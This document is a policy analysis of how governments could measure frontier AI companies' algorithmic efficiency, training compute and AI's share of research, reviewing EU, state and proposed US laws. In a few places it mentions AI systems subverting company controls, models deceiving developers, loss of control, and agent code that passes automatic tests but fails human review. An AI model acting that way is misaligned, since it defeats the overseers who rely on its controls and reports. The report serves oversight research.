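A pretraining test would have missed most of what reasoning models gained in 2024. A second reference run could cover post-training. Every company would start from the same open base model and get a fixed amount of compute, including compute for the model's practice attempts. An examiner would then test the resulting models on unseen tasks, with a limit on compute per answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that focusing on post-training could also make efficiency cheaper to measure.

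Such a test would be less reliable than one based on loss. A small base model may never succeed at the hard tasks from which a frontier model learns, so reinforcement learning could look less useful than it is. A company's methods may also suit its own base models better than the shared one. And measuring how efficiently a company can reach a fixed score doesn't show the highest score it could reach. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which reaching 50% takes fewer resources every year while the best model stays at 75%.

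### Holding back the best methods

A company close to a legal or self-imposed limit on the pace of progress would have a reason to understate its progress by using second-rate methods in its reference runs. A company trying to impress investors would have a reason to exaggerate it, and might tune its first run badly so that the next looked like a breakthrough.

The rules could require the company to use the methods from its latest large training run and let an auditor compare the code for the two runs. The auditor could also independently repeat the cheapest run for $1,400. Agreeing on how to count the operations shouldn't be an obstacle. *Measuring Training Compute*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which is negligible compared with a 2.5× gain.

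Hiding an acceleration would get harder over time. A company that always held back methods worth a factor of 2 in efficiency would still report the right growth rate. But if its efficiency grew 9× a year and it wanted to report 3×, it would have to hide a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two. By then its frontier models would be far better than anyone would predict from its reference runs.

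That check fails for methods the company has discovered but not yet used in a large run. An auditor also could not easily prove that a company had tuned a run badly on purpose. Access to the company's experiment logs would help, because the auditor could see whether researchers had got better results in similar tests.

### Tuning to the test

Brunborg's record shows how much a contest can reward methods that suit its particular test. A tiny model has little room to memorise common phrases, so hints about them save it a lot of training. A frontier model has already learned those phrases and would probably gain much less. Changing the model's size would expose a trick like this, but changing the task is a stronger protection.

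AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, tests each entry on a range of tasks. The competition described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) used eight known tasks and six held-out ones. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a later version that measures the time each entry needs to reach a set target on nine tasks, from translation to predicting the properties of molecules. Testing on so many tasks takes a lot of computing. Judging the competition's 17 entries required more than 4,000 training runs and 49,240 hours on machines with eight chips each.

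A regulator could keep its test text private and replace part of it every year, keeping enough of the old text to link each year's results to the last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also recommends private benchmarks for government tests of capability. A rule for separating real improvements from random variation would also help. *Record submissions*, the rules for OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, requires a minimum improvement and enough repeated runs to show that chance alone would produce such a good result less than 1% of the time.

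Training data is a bigger loophole, because a company could use a frontier model to write ideal training text for the small one. The reference run would then look much more efficient than it was, since the frontier model's compute wouldn't be counted. The company should therefore do each run twice, once on a fixed public dataset and once on its own data, and state how much compute it used to prepare its data. The first run isolates improvements in algorithms, and comparing the two shows how much the company's data adds. But a private test can't show which improvements in data are real, because training on text that resembles the test will always raise the score.

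### Keeping methods secret

The report would contain only a few numbers, such as the compute needed at each rung. Chan and colleagues rate efficiency figures as low to moderate in sensitivity and expect leading companies to publish good results voluntarily. Fist and colleagues consider the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable because competitors probably already know most of the industry-level facts. Anthropic evidently saw more risk, since it redacted METR's estimates of the company's algorithmic progress.

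Companies could report their own results confidentially and let the government publish an average, but the government would still need to see each company's figure, because an average can hide the one company whose progress has sped up. If three companies' efficiency grew 3× a year and a fourth's grew 9×, the geometric mean would be 3.9×, which could look like a slight speedup across the industry.

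Auditing is the harder problem, because an auditor can't check that a company used its best methods without seeing them. An auditor could work on the company's premises, as METR did, and take away only the results. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would remove the difficulty by making nearly all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public at once, as part of a deal between the United States and China. Without such a deal, the public would have to trust the auditor's word that the company had used its best methods.

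## What laws and bills require developers to report

No law yet requires an AI developer to repeat a standard training run or to report how fast its methods are improving. The laws in force mostly concern the dangers of individual models, so they require companies to describe risks, tests and accidents. European law also covers training compute. Some American proposals would go further, because a regulator has to measure the pace of AI development before limiting it.

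### Compute figures in European law

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest duty to disclose hardware use. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and to provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, or of learning that they will. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends.

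The EU AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as part of training compute, and outside estimates often omit both. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the errors are independent, an official could use such estimates to compare the compute of two models to within a factor of about 1.45, whereas the best public estimates allow a comparison only to within a factor of 4.7.

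A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its documentation form has fields for compute, training time and energy. Signatories that develop the largest models also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and test results by the time the model goes on the market. Officials have to protect trade secrets. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

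These rules could give officials good figures on the physical compute used for each released model. But most of the duties apply only when a developer puts a model on the European market, so officials would learn little about experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute, or about models a company keeps for its own research.

### Risk summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a short report when they release such a model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and, about every three months, send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

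New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely, but it allows only 72 hours for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

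A company must determine whether its model exceeds 10²⁶ operations to know whether California's law applies, but it doesn't have to report the number to the state. The quarterly summaries are more useful because they cover unreleased models. A summary might mention that a new model speeds up research, if the company treats this as a catastrophic risk. But two companies can describe similar models very differently, and written descriptions of risk can't be plotted as a trend.

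### An American rule that never took effect

The US government came close to collecting compute data in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a rule to require these reports regularly.

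Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau whether it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large computing cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, protects confidential business information.

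President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. Officials lost a source of advance notice about hardware. A quarterly record of planned runs and new clusters would have helped them judge whether a later jump in capability followed an unusual increase in compute, though it would not have measured efficiency.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size:

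| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model at release; confidential incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Published risk framework, yearly audit, and a confidential summary every three months of risks from internal use |
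| Very large frontier | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

To find out which of the bill's duties apply, a developer would have to add up its training compute and its development spending. These are two of the numbers needed to attribute progress to hardware or algorithms, but the bill would not require developers to report either. The public report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and risk assessments. The yearly registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

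The bill would also have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, review its compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But no company would have to report its efficiency, and the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a capability that takes the threshold amount of compute today would take only a ninth as much after two years, when the first review would be due. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

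The licensed auditors would be better placed to obtain the missing data. A very large developer would have to give its auditor the unredacted records and the access to staff and systems that the assessment reasonably requires. Applicants for an auditor's licence would submit their metrics and methods to the Under Secretary, so the government could favour those who plan to track training compute and efficiency. But the auditor's job is to judge whether the developer controls catastrophic risks well enough, and a developer could argue that its rate of efficiency gains is irrelevant to that.

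Two other House bills are narrower. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require some developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department, and the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on public information about training data and algorithms. The second could help explain why two models trained with the same compute differ, though algorithms are what developers are least willing to describe publicly.

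### Bills that would limit the pace

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI research, according to AI Futures Project. By December, lawmakers had begun to write limits on the pace of this research into bills.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The licence application would be a natural place to report training compute and test results, but it would come too late for models used only internally.

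The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring attribution. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, first published an outline. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the outline as a minimum that states could exceed. The later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs".

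A limit on inputs would work badly without a measure of efficiency. If CAISI allowed training compute to grow only 2× a year while AI-assisted research raised efficiency 9× a year, effective compute would grow 18× a year, faster than the 12× from ordinary hardware and software growth in the earlier examples. CAISI could limit capabilities directly, but it would then depend on benchmark scores, which are noisy and take months to show a change.

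Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would be about five times as efficient by then, and CAISI would have no record of the change unless companies had kept one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for similar powers. It proposes legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider effort to pace the frontier. To enforce the speed limit, a regulator would need to know how much of the research AI already does. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

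### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three.

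The accord asks companies to monitor capabilities during training, so a board committee may see results for unreleased models, but it doesn't ask companies to send those results to the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory duties.

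It could still lead to common measures, since the signers promised to meet regularly and set standards. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested using these talks to discuss perplexity. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the auditors' instructions covered training compute and efficiency, companies could start recording both before Congress passes a law.

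### What attribution needs and what the rules provide

In the next table, "required" means a developer must record the figure and give it to officials, at least on request. "Partial" means a required report may contain some of the information. "Possible" means officials could demand the information under a broader power. "Absent" means the instrument contains no such duty.

| Quantity | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 and RAISE | 2024 US proposed rule | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act draft | White House accord |
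|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | Required | Absent | Possible | Absent | Possible | Absent |
| Compute split | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible | Absent |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible | Absent |
| Pretraining loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible | Absent |
| Scores of unreleased models | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Government would test them | Voluntary, to the board |
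| Share of research done by AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible | Absent |

The MONITOR Act has no column because published descriptions cover its licence and not the contents of an application.

The only cell marked "required" concerns hardware. European officials could use that information to check whether an improved model took much more compute than the last one. To estimate efficiency as well, they would need a comparable measure of each model's quality, such as loss on a shared test.

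Companies have filled some of the gaps voluntarily. OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December. Anthropic has also released a one-week snapshot of its compute split and let METR publish scores for unreleased models. Neither company has to continue, and either could stop in the quarter when its figures became most interesting. Outsiders would not know whether it had stopped for commercial reasons or because progress had sped up.

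### Proposed measures of AI's part in research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and want companies and independent groups to start collecting data on them, with government support. The measures include the yearly gain in efficiency, the share of research spending that goes to capital (mainly chips) instead of staff, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the company's controls.

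The capital share is easy to calculate from accounts but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $4 billion on research compute, a capital share of 80%. The share rises to 89% if AI agents let the company halve its staff costs, but also if it keeps all its researchers and doubles its compute to train larger models. The first case is automation and the second is a hardware boom, and monitors could distinguish them only if the company reported its compute by purpose.

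Records of how researchers spend their time are more direct evidence of whether AI is doing some of the research. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time reviewing agents' work, AI has probably taken over some of the research. But these records don't show how much faster the research goes.

METR has tested a more direct method, a randomized trial, which its *Progress Report* (2025) recommends for early warning of faster AI research. Experienced programmers worked on real tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With early-2025 tools, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers believed AI had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is still the best reason not to rely on staff surveys.

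A similar trial inside an AI company could be small, because the effects companies now report are large. Suppose the time for a task typically varies by a factor of 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in its natural logarithm), and half the tasks are done without AI. The standard error of the logarithm of the measured speedup is then 2/√n for n tasks, or 0.32 for 40 tasks. A 4× speedup and a 12× speedup differ by 1.1 on this scale, about 3.5 standard errors, so a trial of 40 tasks could distinguish them. Detecting a 19% slowdown at two standard errors would take about 530 tasks.

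If a task takes one day with AI and 12 days without it, the 20 tasks in the trial's comparison group would take researchers 220 extra days. The trial would also miss projects that people attempt only because AI makes them practical. Somebody would have to judge the quality of the results, because METR found that code from an AI agent often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. For the same reason, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research that it does.

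Another method can start without a company's cooperation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares changes in human review with evidence of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. This comparison can show whether people check less of the work as AI does more of it, though closed laboratories may work differently.

The main proposals would fill these gaps:

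| Proposal | Quantity it would supply |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed performance | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Breakdown of progress by source, as the Institute for Progress suggests | Training compute and algorithmic efficiency |
| Shared limits on perplexity, as OpenAI suggests | Pretraining loss |
| Capital share of research spending | AI's share of research, but only together with the compute split |
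| Researchers' time | AI's share of research, without the speedup |
| Randomised trial with and without AI | The speedup that AI gives to researchers |
| Investigation with internal access, like METR's at Anthropic | Most of the table, with much of the evidence confidential |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | None of the six quantities |

The last row matters for safety, but a company could have no incidents while its research speeds up rapidly. The FRONTIER Act's definitions of a critical safety incident cover theft of a model, serious harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer, but not a sudden jump in research speed.

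### When reports would fall due

Most current reporting duties begin when a company releases a model or discovers an incident, and neither date is well suited to measuring progress. If a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for research in February and releases it in August, a report made at release comes seven months after the model was finished. Efficiency that grows 3× a year would nearly double in that time.

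A workable schedule would borrow the EU's notice for large runs and California's regular reports:

| Quantity | What would trigger a report | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planning and finishing any run above a set size, with two weeks to report | Chip-hours, energy use and cloud bills |
| Loss and capability scores | The end of any such run, whether or not the company releases the model | A private test on the stored model |
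| Compute split | The end of each quarter | Job logs, which must add up to the total for every cluster |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A fixed date every six months | Repeating the smallest reference run |
| AI's share of research | A fixed date every six months | Agent logs, interviews and a randomised trial |

Energy use provides a simple check on reported compute. In the earlier example, a 100-megawatt site full of H100 chips performed 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which takes 216 gigawatt-hours. If the company reported that energy but only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its chips would have run at about 9% of their peak speed, far below the usual 30 to 50%. An honest company might have an explanation, such as a failed run, which would show up in its job logs.

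### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies have reason to worry about these reports, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. A rival that learns that efficiency doubled in six months knows there is an improvement worth looking for, even without learning how it was achieved.

Confidential filing answers much of this objection. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company could black out trade secrets in its public reports, but would have to justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Officials could open the confidential risk summaries and incident reports only if they had a specific need to know. An auditor could be required to read sensitive material on the company's premises, without copying it or taking notes.

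The bill weakens this protection by letting any state attorney general request the incident reports and risk summaries too. That may be sensible for accidents, but dozens of extra copies of efficiency figures would add risk without helping anyone interpret them. A separate filing with fewer readers would be better for those figures.

The text also seems to contradict itself about the yearly audit. One clause gives federal officials the redacted audit report, while another requires companies to give them the full version of anything published with redactions. If the first clause prevailed, a company could withhold the same evidence from the government as from the public, which would repeat the main weakness of METR's published assessment.

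### Cost and false reports

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. The burden of reporting is a weak objection for the largest developers. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, in a quarter when Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion. The same reports would burden a small developer much more, which is a good reason to require them only from developers in the FRONTIER Act's largest category.

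The concern that companies will game the reporting rules is harder to dismiss. A company near a limit would have reason to classify capabilities research as safety work, or to choose a definition that gives a smaller number. The differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the wording matters.

The July text forbids knowingly false statements in the public report on a new model, but not in the confidential summaries of internal use. A general federal law against lying to the government would still apply to those summaries. Employees are another safeguard, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft protected whistleblowers.

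Inspectors can also compare documents a company prepares for different readers. A company selling shares has to give investors accurate accounts of its spending, so understating its research compute to a regulator would be risky if those accounts showed a much larger total.

### Could officials use the figures?

The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary a lot of work but does little to set up the office. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets of regulations due within 180 days. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions. An office that is still hiring staff could make little use of thousands of pages of training logs.

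The earlier draft addressed this problem more clearly. It would have made CAISI responsible for monitoring AI progress and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That money would pay for many specialists, even after covering CAISI's other duties.

Outside auditors can supply expertise, but officials still have to decide which results require action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says this is difficult for any measure of automation, and notes that Chan and colleagues do not clearly define when automation becomes excessive. Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its ability to oversee agents without saying which values would lead it to limit its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for the overall pace of progress,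 but not for these figures.

Officials could decide more easily from a few comparable measures than from a large collection of logs. If a half-yearly efficiency figure jumped, an official could see that the pace of progress had changed without understanding the new methods. The official could then ask for that half-year's compute split and send an auditor to find out what the company had done differently.
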